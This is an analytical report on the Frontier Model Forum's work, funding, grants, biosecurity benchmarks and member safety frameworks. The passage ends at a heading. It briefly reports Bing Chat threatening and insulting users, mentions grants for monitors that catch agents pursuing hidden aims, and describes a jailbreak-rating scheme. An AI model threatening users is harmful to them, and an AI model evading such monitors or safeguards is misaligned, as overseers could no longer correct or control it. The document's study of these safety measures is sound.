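# The Frontier Model Forum's progress reports, 2023 to 2025: what it claimed and what outsiders found

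## The Forum, its reports and its early promises

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit organisation in which six large AI developers work together on the safety of their most capable systems. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in a joint press release dated 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. "Frontier AI" is the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

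The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information about both. In 2023 the Forum also had a fourth mandate, to support uses of AI against society's biggest problems, but it had stopped listing it by August 2024. The remaining mandates mostly concern severe harm to the public, especially from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyber attacks. For membership purposes, the Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The definition is deliberately loose so that a company somewhat behind the leader can still take part.

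The Forum has no power over the companies that belong to it. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, and is funded by its members' fees. Its first tax return, reproduced on the website Siviq, shows that its voting members control it. They form a single class, and each appoints one director. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, publish guidelines for measuring and limiting those risks, have review processes that can delay or suspend a release, and promise at least three years of funding. The page names no penalty for a member that later stops meeting these conditions. The members agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, but they accepted that deadline at the Seoul AI summit of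 May 2024, not through the Forum.

The membership seems to have stayed at six since Amazon and Meta joined. In June 2026 Legis1, reporting on a congressional hearing, still listed Meta among the companies behind the Forum. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, released in autumn 2026, carries endorsements from the other five members but not from Meta, which is only weak evidence that Meta has left. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

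### Five accounts of its own progress

The Forum has reported on its work five times. The dates below are those on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page.

- 25 October 2023: a joint press release by the four founders, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. It has names and a sum of money in it, and most of the rest is in the future tense.
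- 21 December 2023: the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), a short and cheerful newsletter from the new executive director, with more plans in it than results.
- 29 August 2024 (not late 2024, as it is sometimes dated): *Progress Update: Advancing Frontier AI Safety in 2024 and Beyond*, in which the Frontier Model Forum described five working groups, or "workstreams", on biology, cyber threats, the security of AI systems, safety evaluations and safety frameworks. It is drier than its predecessors and more technical.
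- 22 December 2025: the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, thirteen pages with a board list, accounts of each workstream and, for the first time, some finances.
- 16 February 2026: a progress update on a single subject, the sharing of information about threats to frontier AI and its vulnerabilities.

The fourth report came nearly sixteen months after the third, and its tone is different. In 2023 the Forum mostly made promises, which a reader can check by seeing whether it did what it said on time. By the end of 2025 it was making claims about quality. In *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, which opens the annual report, Meserole called the Forum's technical reports "the most comprehensive and in-depth resource to date" on putting frontier risk management into practice. Checking that claim requires reading the technical reports themselves.

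### The announcement of October 2023

The October release introduced Chris Meserole as the Forum's first executive director. He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he had directed the initiative on AI and emerging technology. His background was in technology policy and governance, not building AI models.

It also announced the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million for outside research. The money was to come from the four companies and four philanthropic sources: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The founders did not say how much each would give. *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), OpenAI's copy of the announcement, adds in a footnote that the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed. The Forum's own copy omits this caveat. The Meridian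 Institute, an outside non-profit, would run the fund with an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grant-making experience. The fund's main purpose was to pay for new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities.

Earlier in 2023, the founders had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. They also described the fund as an important part of keeping that commitment. This somewhat overstates the fund's role, because paying academics to design evaluations is useful but doesn't give outsiders a way to report a flaw in a product and get it fixed.

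The third item was Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?*, a document dated the day before the announcement. Red teaming, a term borrowed from military and security exercises, means attacking a system to find out where it fails. AI companies were all using the term in 2023, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. In the document, the companies agreed to define it as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. In their account, red teaming covers the whole system, including its data and the applications built on it, as well as the model's output. The process is also meant to repeat. The red team's findings guide larger-scale measurement and the choice of safeguards, and then the developers run the tests again to see whether the safeguards worked. The rest of the brief consists of case studies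 from the member companies. Microsoft's concerns Bing Chat, the search chatbot it built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and begins in October 2022, when Microsoft learned of the new model and expected its own product teams to want it.

The companies also said they were developing a "responsible disclosure process" through which AI developers could tell each other about vulnerabilities or dangerous capabilities in their models, and about the remedies. They said some of them had already discovered capabilities relevant to national security. An agreement on such sharing followed in March 2025. The companies also said the Forum would set up an advisory board over the coming months, with "a range of perspectives and expertise", to guide its strategy and priorities.

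Some people who followed AI safety closely had been enthusiastic about the Forum in July, but they expected commitments and best practices in the October release and found neither. They thought the red-teaming brief was close to worthless because it consisted mostly of four companies describing what they had already done. Microsoft's chapter bothered them most. Bing Chat had threatened and insulted some of its users within days of its launch in February 2023, yet they complained that Microsoft neither acknowledged a failure of red teaming nor explained what it would do differently. They welcomed the fund but thought it was small, and disliked not knowing how much of it came from the companies. They also objected that nobody had explained how the Forum would work, and that it had said nothing about extreme risks or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers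 intend.

The documents support some of these criticisms. The release contains no commitment by any company to change how it builds or releases models, and it gives no breakdown of the money. The complaint about alignment is weaker. The research areas that the founders listed for the Forum in July included scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work humans cannot easily check) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Both are ordinarily considered alignment research, although neither came up again in October.

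In fairness to the Forum, it barely existed at this point. According to the tax return, it hired Meserole in October 2023 and its next employee in March 2024. So whoever wrote the red-teaming brief worked for the member companies, and an agreed definition is a reasonable first product for a working group in a field that lacked one. I doubt this defence would do much to persuade a critic, because the member companies had plenty of other staff.

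Four of the richest AI developers in the world could have made the missing commitments without paid Forum staff.

### Promises kept and a promise dropped

In the December newsletter Meserole set out four plans for 2024: a call for research proposals, an advisory board, more papers on safety topics, and new members. All of these happened except the advisory board. The AI Safety Fund opened its first round of research grants in April 2024. The next paper, on measuring the computing power used in training, appeared on 2 May 2024, a little over six months after the red-teaming brief, and many more followed. On 20 May the Frontier Model Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining, after showing that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safeguards.

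The advisory board is the exception. The founders promised it in July 2023 and again in October, and in December Meserole wrote that the Forum would announce the board's members. The Forum's undated *Our purpose* page repeats the July wording, which promised the board "over the coming months". The progress reports after December 2023, including the August 2024 update and the December 2025 annual report, don't mention the board. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions an executive director and an operating board of member representatives, and its news list has no entry for an advisory board. The Forum could have formed one quietly, but it had said it would announce the members. Most likely, it dropped the idea and never explained why.

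This matters more than most missed deadlines, since the advisory board was the one part of the design that would have given outsiders a standing voice in the Forum's priorities. The board that does exist has six members, one from each company:

| Company | Director in the 2025 annual report | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
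| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

At least four of the six work in policy or public affairs, and none has a research title. The tax return for the Forum's first year counts four of five voting directors as "independent", which on that form means roughly that a director takes no pay from the organisation and does no business with it. The companies had appointed all four, and each worked about an hour a week for the Forum.

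Outside experts can also contribute on subjects the Forum has already chosen. The Forum invites them to workshops, and in autumn 2026 it opened its scheme for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) to public comment until 21 December.

### "Not to lobby"

An industry body with a board of policy executives is easily suspected of lobbying. The Forum addressed this in its August 2024 update, writing, "Our goal is to inform and educate, not to lobby." It now states more categorically on its website that it "does not engage in lobbying". US law does not require this of the Forum, because it limits lobbying by charities but not by trade associations.

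The tax return gives the statement limited support. In the schedule on political activity, the Forum answered yes when asked whether it had done only in-house lobbying costing $2,000 or less, which is compatible with having done none. But the return covers only the period up to the end of June 2024, and the Forum's recorded dealings with the US government mostly came later. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it published five responses to official consultations. Four were on fairly technical matters: misuse of powerful models, chemical and biological models, standards for testing, and the security of AI agents. The other, in March 2025, was on the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme for national AI policy.

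On 4 June 2026 the executive director, Meserole, also testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) describes the hearing as partly about "policy solutions". Another witness was a vice president of Google, a member firm. Legis1 described Meserole as representing the six companies, which it listed by name.

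None of this is lobbying in the legal sense. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, the federal law under which lobbyists register, exempts testimony to a congressional committee and written comments in a public proceeding. So the Forum's statement is accurate in that sense, at least on this evidence. But the Forum does some lobbying in the everyday sense, because six companies fund it and it advises the government on rules those companies may have to follow. Its response on the AI Action Plan is the hardest of these activities to describe as education.

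### A small organisation

In its annual report, the Forum put its operating revenue at $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. If the report's two spending charts follow the order in which the Forum lists the years, 55% of spending went to programmes, 42% to administration and 3% to development in 2024. In 2025 the shares were 61%, 35% and 4%.

The Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024 appears to agree with the annual report on the first of those years. It shows revenue of $2,001,096, all but about $1,100 of it from membership dues. The return calls this the 2023 financial year, while the annual report would call it 2024. The report must name years by the date they end, since a 2025 year that began in July 2025 would not have been over when the report came out that December.

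The annual report does not say how much the Forum spent. In its first year it spent $1,026,420, about half of its income. Pay and benefits took $401,888, legal fees $202,278 and advertising $165,105. The Forum spent about twice as much on advertising as on wages for staff other than the executive director, though it hired the first of those staff only in March 2024. If the 55% for programmes is right, the Forum spent roughly $565,000 on AI safety work that year. The return does not split spending between programmes and administration, so it cannot confirm the percentage, and no outside accountant had audited the books.

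The revenue figures also suggest a flat annual membership fee of $500,000. The Forum had four founding members and $2 million in revenue in its first year, then six members and $3 million in its second. At the end of June 2024 it was owed exactly $500,000. The fee is an inference from round numbers, but if it is right, each company paid less than the cost of employing a few senior engineers.

The return lists zero for grants. The AI Safety Fund was by far the largest sum connected with the Forum, and until 2025 the Meridian Institute managed it separately.

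## The AI Safety Fund: money promised, granted and used

The AI Safety Fund was slow to spend its money. In October 2023 the founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised a call for proposals within a few months, with grants "shortly after". By the end of 2025 the fund had made 23 awards in two rounds. The first round was awarded by invitation in 2024. The second was open to outside applicants and took a year from call to award.

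### From pledge to grants

The first round had no open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024), the money was going to "solicited grantees", which seems to mean researchers the fund had approached itself. They could study only models that companies had already deployed. The fund intended to publish the grantees' names that July.

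It is unclear when the fund paid its first grants. The Frontier Model Forum's August 2024 update refers both to "completing an initial round" of the fund and to having "recently solicited an initial round of proposals". The fund may have invited proposals in the spring and chosen among them by August, but the wording could also mean that it had not yet paid out any money. If "completing" means that the fund had made its awards, it made them between April and late August 2024, six to ten months after the pledge. The round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. Because the invitations were private, outsiders can't measure the time between the first call and the first grants, but if these dates are right, it was ten months at most.

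The AI Safety Fund's first open call came almost thirteen months after the pledge. Its *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on biosecurity, opened on 18 November 2024 and closed on 20 January 2025. Parallel calls covered cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The fund offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year, and expected to support eight to ten across biosecurity and cybersecurity.

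More than 100 proposals came in. The Forum made the awards in November 2025 and named the 11 recipients on 11 December in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They shared more than $5.2 million, an average of about $475,000 each. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, is building monitors to catch AI agents that pursue hidden aims. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools, and a University of Toronto team is studying how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents.

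These applicants had waited ten months since the deadline, nearly as long as the longest project the fund would pay for. Such a delay matters in this field, because a team that proposed in January 2025 to test the current models would have ended up testing their successors.

### Who ran the fund

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy that had worked since 1997 on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health, managed the fund until 2025. The fund was never fully independent of the companies, since its advisory committee was to include some of their experts. But in its 2024 call, the AI Safety Fund described itself as "independent of its funders" and told applicants that critical views of those funders would not rule them out. It also had a conflict-of-interest policy.

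The Meridian Institute (2025) then ran out of money and announced on 12 May 2025 that it would lay off most of its staff and close by the end of September. The Forum dates the announcement to June. The closure probably explains part of the delay to the second round, although the proposals had been pending for almost four months by then.

The Forum took over administration of the fund. In a homepage notice, preserved in an unofficial copy, the AI Safety Fund justified the choice by citing the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to align research spending with new safety priorities. That connection is also the problem, because the fund's purpose is independent testing of those developers' models. The fund's manager now answers to a board of company appointees. An earlier version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* webpage described the fund as "administered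 independently by Meridian Prime", but a later version applies "independent" only to the research.

There is no sign that the Forum has turned down a project because it might embarrass a member. The second round includes work that could do so, such as a study by the research group FAR.AI of the "safety-adversary gap" in large language models. But applicants submitted those proposals under Meridian's terms, and it is unclear who made the final choice. The Forum mentioned a "rigorous review process" without naming the reviewers or the advisory committee. A round that the Forum designs and judges by itself would be better evidence of whether it will fund such work.

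SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit and one of the fund's grantees, described a stricter separation when it took a grant from the OpenAI Foundation for the early detection of outbreaks. It said that its model evaluators have separate leadership and budgets from the detection team, and that the grant would not influence what it says about OpenAI's models. The AI Safety Fund's grants can't be kept separate from evaluation in this way, because they pay for the evaluations themselves.

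### Adding up the money

The published figures don't quite meet.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| First round, 2024, 12 recipients | $4 million |
| Second round, November 2025, 11 recipients | more than $5.2 million |
| Both rounds together | more than $9.2 million |
| Money "allocated", in Meserole's annual letter | more than $10 million |
| Size of the fund, in the same annual report | $12 million |

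So roughly $800,000 separates the two rounds from the sum in the letter, and up to $2.8 million separates them from the whole fund.

Several things could account for the gap. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics. The study compares novices helped by an AI model with novices who have only the internet. The Forum did not say how much the study cost. It asked readers to send questions to the fund's email address, which may mean that the fund was paying, but its annual report also mentioned "direct funding to grantees" as separate from the fund.

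SecureBio may account for some of the rest. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the previous year, reported several grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", evidently a misnaming of the Frontier Model Forum. The grants supported research on AI agents, work on operational security and follow-up to earlier pilots. Only the research on AI agents clearly matches a project on the second-round list.

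Meridian presumably charged something for running the fund, and some of the money was unspent. As of August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed only two rounds and mentioned "remaining funds" for narrow, urgent projects. The claim of more than $10 million may well be true, especially as "allocated" is looser than "granted", but the Forum's public accounts of the fund don't include the figures needed to confirm it.

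They also still don't show how much came from the companies and how much from the philanthropists. The Packard Foundation's pledge was tentative in October 2023, but it seems to have gone ahead, since the foundation is now listed as a supporter. Amazon and Meta are not listed. Without the split, it is hard to credit the four founding companies with any particular generosity.

The fund is also small compared with others in the field. The Alignment Project, a coalition under the UK's AI Security Institute that supports research on making AI systems do what people intend, has £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about three times the Forum's fund, and the project's first cohort alone has 60 projects. Private philanthropy also gives money faster. In June 2025 Good Ventures, a foundation, recorded grants of $8.3 million to the Center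 for a New American Security, a think tank, and $3.4 million to the University of California, Berkeley, for a benchmark of AI's offensive cyber abilities. Together, those two grants come to about as much as the AI Safety Fund has had since it began.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Even a small fund can pay for useful work, and the annual report features two results. The better known is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. It tests troubleshooting knowledge that experienced scientists pass on to each other but seldom write down. SecureBio worked on it with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC.

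Chow reported the results in *Time* magazine in April 2025, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. Scores were also rising quickly, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet going from 26.9% to 33.6% between its June and October 2024 versions.

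A high benchmark score does not show that a novice with a chatbot could do the work. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio and its AI team, say it is an open question how benchmark results translate into real-world risk. The laboratory study with Sentinel Bio addresses that question more directly by testing what people manage to do.

Still, AI companies have responded to the test, whose results SecureBio sent them months before publication. xAI released a risk management framework that acknowledged the paper and listed safeguards it might use. OpenAI told Chow that it had added protections against biological misuse to its newest models, though it is not clear that the test prompted them. Anthropic reported scores in the documents that accompany its models but proposed no specific measures, and Google declined to comment. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security,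 thought such voluntary action inadequate because less careful companies can skip it.

A developer can also use a benchmark without being bound by it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that lists the virology test among its benchmarks. But that developer's stated condition for deployment is that the model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries from an internal question set. The developer planned to add limits based on other benchmarks later.

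The test was still in use in November 2026, when the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covered its text-only questions. The report puts the full set at 279 questions, so SecureBio may have removed some. Beam also scored 61% on a related SecureBio test, against a human-expert baseline of 31%.

Governments have shown interest too. According to Mueller and Donoughe, the test came up throughout a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI and biosecurity. In February 2026, SecureBio announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen SecureBio, as part of a consortium under FAR.AI, to develop biological evaluations to support the EU's AI Act (SecureBio 2026). Over three years, SecureBio will build existing tests, including this one, into the Commission's assessments. This is probably the best outside evidence that the fund backed something worthwhile.

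The fund's share of the credit is less certain. The Forum has not published the size of the grant, and *Time*'s article does not mention the fund. SecureBio also had other backers. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records $37,000 for a study of how groups of experts do on the test, and Open Philanthropy also gave SecureBio $4 million over three years for general support. The AI Safety Fund's grant was money well spent if it was near the first-round average of $333,000.

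### The bacterial biothreat benchmark

The second featured result is a benchmark from Nemesys Insights, a research firm, for the risk that a language model might help someone carry out a biological attack with bacteria. The Frontier Model Forum reused its wording from June when it described the three research papers as "forthcoming" in its annual report of 22 December 2025. The researchers had already posted all three on 9 December.

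The papers share the title *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. In part I, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) set out a hierarchy of the scientific and practical tasks an attacker would face, and allowed for attackers of differing skill. In part II, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts and cut them to 1,010, keeping those that could show whether a model gives real help.

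In Part III, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave the prompts to one unnamed model and had experts score its answers from 0 to 10. The model refused only 8.1% of the prompts, whereas the researchers would expect a safe model to refuse most of them. Its answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for hazard. About 10% of answers crossed the lower, more cautious threshold on all three measures, and 1% crossed the higher one. The researchers gave the model an overall grade of B+ or A-, depending on the threshold, and judged the risk relatively low.

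Some of their figures conflict. One measure counts an answer as worrying if it is hazardous, or if it is both accurate and complete. Under the cautious threshold, 47.6% of answers qualify overall, yet the share is at least 75% in every category, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. The error is probably in the category breakdown, because only 17.8% of answers counted as hazardous and 42.3% as complete, so at most about 60% could qualify. The overall grades therefore seem unaffected.

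A more serious limit is that Ackerman and colleagues had no access to a version of the model without its safeguards, although they recommend testing both versions where possible. The fund could pay them, but they still lacked this access, which a developer could have given them. Their paper does not name a funder.

There is much less evidence that others use this benchmark. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a biosafety evaluation of two AI agents and three chatbots, used exploratory prompts written for the study instead of a single standard test. Nemesys Insights belongs to the consortium working for the European Commission, but SecureBio's announcement mentions only the virology test.

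## Published guidance on safety practices

The Forum's own output is mostly written guidance. By the end of 2025 it had published twelve issue briefs, each describing practices or defining terms on one subject, and four longer technical reports. In the Forum's annual report, Meserole claimed that the Forum had "played a key role in pioneering" frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' policies for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from their models.

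These frameworks mostly work by if-then rules. A company names a level of dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and describes the safeguards it will need if a model reaches that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the non-profit SaferAI, gives an example from OpenAI. A model meets one of the company's thresholds if it speeds up AI research so much that a generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months.

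### The workstreams

When the Frontier Model Forum described its five workstreams in August 2024, most had only just begun.

| Workstream | By August 2024 | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | A standing group of experts and some first workshops | Four briefs, on types of test, reporting of results, thresholds and safeguards |
| Cyber threats | A standing group, just starting | One brief, on using AI for cyber defence |
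| Security of AI systems | One brief, on basic security practices | Nothing further |
| Safety evaluations | One brief, on early best practices | A second brief, on types of test before release |
| Safety frameworks | Work begun, nothing published | Two briefs, on components and thresholds, and four technical reports |

The remaining two briefs, on red teaming and on measuring training compute, predate these. By the time of the annual report, the Forum had merged its evaluations workstream into the one on frameworks, leaving four.

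Biology and frameworks account for most of the growth, and the Forum published little on cyber threats by comparison. After the cyber defence brief of November 2024, neither the cyber nor the security workstream published a brief or report of its own for nearly fifteen months, although the Forum counts advanced cyber attacks among its main concerns. Even that brief was for security professionals who wanted to use AI to protect their systems, which is a different problem from stopping attackers from using AI.

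The Forum paid much more attention to the subject in 2026. According to its publications list, it released a technical report in February on managing advanced cyber risks. It also released briefs that year on adversarial distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers), securing AI agents, monitoring models through their written reasoning, and testing models in several languages. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published on 31 July, warned that an AI agent and a specialised biology tool might together have capabilities that testers would miss if they examined each alone.

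The jailbreak rating scheme, still open for public comment, is the most practical of the new documents. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Frontier Model Forum says it will check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they don't, the scheme won't be much help in deciding which jailbreaks to fix first.

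### What the briefs ask of companies

The Forum's first brief on frameworks was *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published on 8 November 2024. It explains that a framework sets thresholds, evaluations and mitigation strategies before a company develops a model, so that the company can handle problems in a principled way when they come up. SaferAI's researchers cite a 2024 Forum document, evidently this one, for their list of what frameworks usually contain: ways of identifying and assessing risks, thresholds, mitigations, commitments to pause, and arrangements for who decides.

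The brief is descriptive. SaferAI groups it with other surveys that identify common elements of frameworks but do not score any company's framework. The Forum also had few frameworks to describe, since by its own account only a handful of companies had published one.

The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published on 12 May 2025, goes a little further. It describes members' existing views as an "emerging industry consensus" on one core threshold for biology, the point at which a model's capabilities "may" call for further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. That wording leaves the company to decide whether they are needed. The paper also offers "initial guidance" recommending what evidence a company should use to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

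Two companies could also endorse the same loosely worded threshold and disagree about whether a particular model had crossed it. Seven months later, SaferAI's researchers found that most companies still defined their thresholds, across all kinds of risk, in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could manage without it. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds.

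The other biology briefs have a similar tone. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts test results into those a company should publish, those it should show only to trusted experts and those it should keep private. This is useful because a detailed account of how a model could help a would-be bioterrorist might itself help one. But the Forum presents the scheme as "preliminary thinking" among its members. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classifies safeguards against people who misuse a model they have legitimate access to.

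Eight of the 18 briefs the Forum had published by the end of July 2026 have "early", "emerging" or "preliminary" in the title. Some of this caution is reasonable in a young field, but it also lets a company disregard those briefs without going back on anything it promised.

This guidance is not binding, but governments have given some of the frameworks themselves legal weight. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and a company that violates its own faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. SaferAI's researchers note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

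### The claim to have pioneered frameworks

The chronology does not support the word "pioneering". Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, when the Forum had one employee. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, and later that month 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to write their own. The Forum's first brief on frameworks appeared almost fourteen months after Anthropic's policy. When the Forum introduced its technical reports, it credited "leading frontier AI developers and research organizations" with refining frameworks since late 2023.

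Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all members, so the claim would be true if the Forum could count their work as its own. But Meserole presented it as something the Forum had achieved by working with its members.

Others had compared the early frameworks before the Forum did. In a progress update on 29 August 2024, the Forum said it aimed to work out the common elements of frameworks. The same day, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which identified elements shared by the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies. These included the threats they covered, the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and the safeguards on released models.

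The Forum can more credibly claim to have codified the practice and helped it spread. Most of the companies that signed up in Seoul had never written a framework. The November brief gave them an outline three months before the deadline, and by April 2025 twelve developers, several of them outside the Forum, had published frameworks. The Forum also held an event on harmonising frameworks at the Paris summit, and outside researchers use its documents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), for instance, cites the Forum when it introduces the subject. It recommends combining the frameworks' innovations with the rigour of international standards, which it describes as too abstract and too slow to keep up with frontier AI.

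It is hard to tell how much the Forum contributed to the spread. Companies could already work from three published examples and METR's comparison, and their promise in Seoul was what obliged them to write anything. The Forum's more detailed guidance also came late. It published *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) on 7 February 2025, only days before the Paris summit, and its first technical report in April. Members may have benefited from this material sooner, since their own experts contributed to it. The Forum could accurately have said that it "helped to codify" these practices.

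### How the companies' frameworks score

SaferAI's study is a detailed outside check on whether best practice is spreading. Its researchers graded 12 companies' frameworks, including those of all six Forum members, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

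Scores ran from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

Among the other members, OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Amazon and Microsoft 18% each. The six members averaged 24% and the six non-members 14%. This gap is at most mildly encouraging for the Forum, because Anthropic and OpenAI raise the members' average and both had frameworks before the Forum had published anything on the subject. The other four members average 19%. G42, an Emirati company outside the Forum, scored higher than all four, at 24%, although SaferAI had helped it write its framework.

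The gaps between members are more awkward for the Forum than the low totals are.

| Practice | A high-scoring member | A low-scoring member |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures against theft of a model | Amazon, 74% | Meta, 10% |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | Anthropic, 75% | OpenAI, 0% |
| A standing committee to advise on risk | OpenAI, 90% | Anthropic, 10% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Amazon, 0% |
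| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Anthropic, 90% | OpenAI, 25% |
| Sharing information with peers and government | Anthropic, 90% | OpenAI, 10% |

Anthropic could copy OpenAI's advisory committee, and OpenAI could copy Anthropic's "responsible scaling officer". The researchers likewise found that adopting the best existing practices across governance would raise a company's score to 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the widest gap in any of the four areas. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so the researchers suggest that AI companies have simply not adopted them. The methods for analyzing risk, by contrast, may not exist yet.

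Meserole claims that the technical reports are the most comprehensive resource available, but they have a large gap. The four published by the end of 2025 cover testing for capabilities, risk categories and thresholds, mitigations, and third-party assessments. None is devoted to how a company should govern its decisions about risk, although the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page mentions "governance and transparency mechanisms" as a possible subject. This is also the area where companies could improve most by copying each other. SaferAI's work offers some depth too, with more than 100,000 words explaining its scores and suggesting improvements for each company.

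The Forum published its report on third-party assessments in August 2025. Four months later, SaferAI's researchers found that none of the 12 company frameworks they reviewed committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

OpenAI's score of 10% for sharing information looks odd, because the Forum's members had signed an agreement nine months earlier to share this kind of information with each other. According to the researchers, OpenAI's framework mentions working with government and industry bodies but does not specify what OpenAI would tell them. Anthropic's framework lists the Forum among the organisations Anthropic would inform. The score reflects only what OpenAI's framework promises, and OpenAI may share much more than that.

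The same caution applies to the whole study. The researchers graded documents, so a company would score badly if it had good practices but a vague framework, and well if it ignored a detailed one. They could check whether a commitment was present, but not whether the process behind it worked. Scoring also took judgment, though they published their reasons. Low marks are to be expected because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and measures a young industry against aviation. Some frameworks have since changed, including Anthropic's, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

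SaferAI also graded the companies, not the Forum, which can't make its members adopt anything. Many of the frameworks dated from around the Paris deadline, before the technical reports existed. A later round of grading would be a fairer test of those reports.

There is some evidence that members still moved away from the guidance. Google DeepMind released a new version of its framework in September 2025, the month after the Forum's report on third-party assessments. The previous version named three internal councils with a role in oversight, but the new one refers to an "appropriate governance function". It also allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. However, the new version is the only one of the 12 frameworks to cover all four kinds of risk that the researchers looked for.

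The researchers worry that if companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standards will lead the rest to lower theirs. They also cite the Forum for the opposing argument, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are right, and the usual solution is for competitors to agree on a common minimum. The Forum is an obvious place to do that, but so far it has described thresholds without requiring any.

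So the study is at least a poor sign for the Forum's main task. Its members have worked together since 2023 or 2024 to identify best practices, but by the end of 2025 they had not adopted many of each other's in their frameworks.

### A separate standards authority

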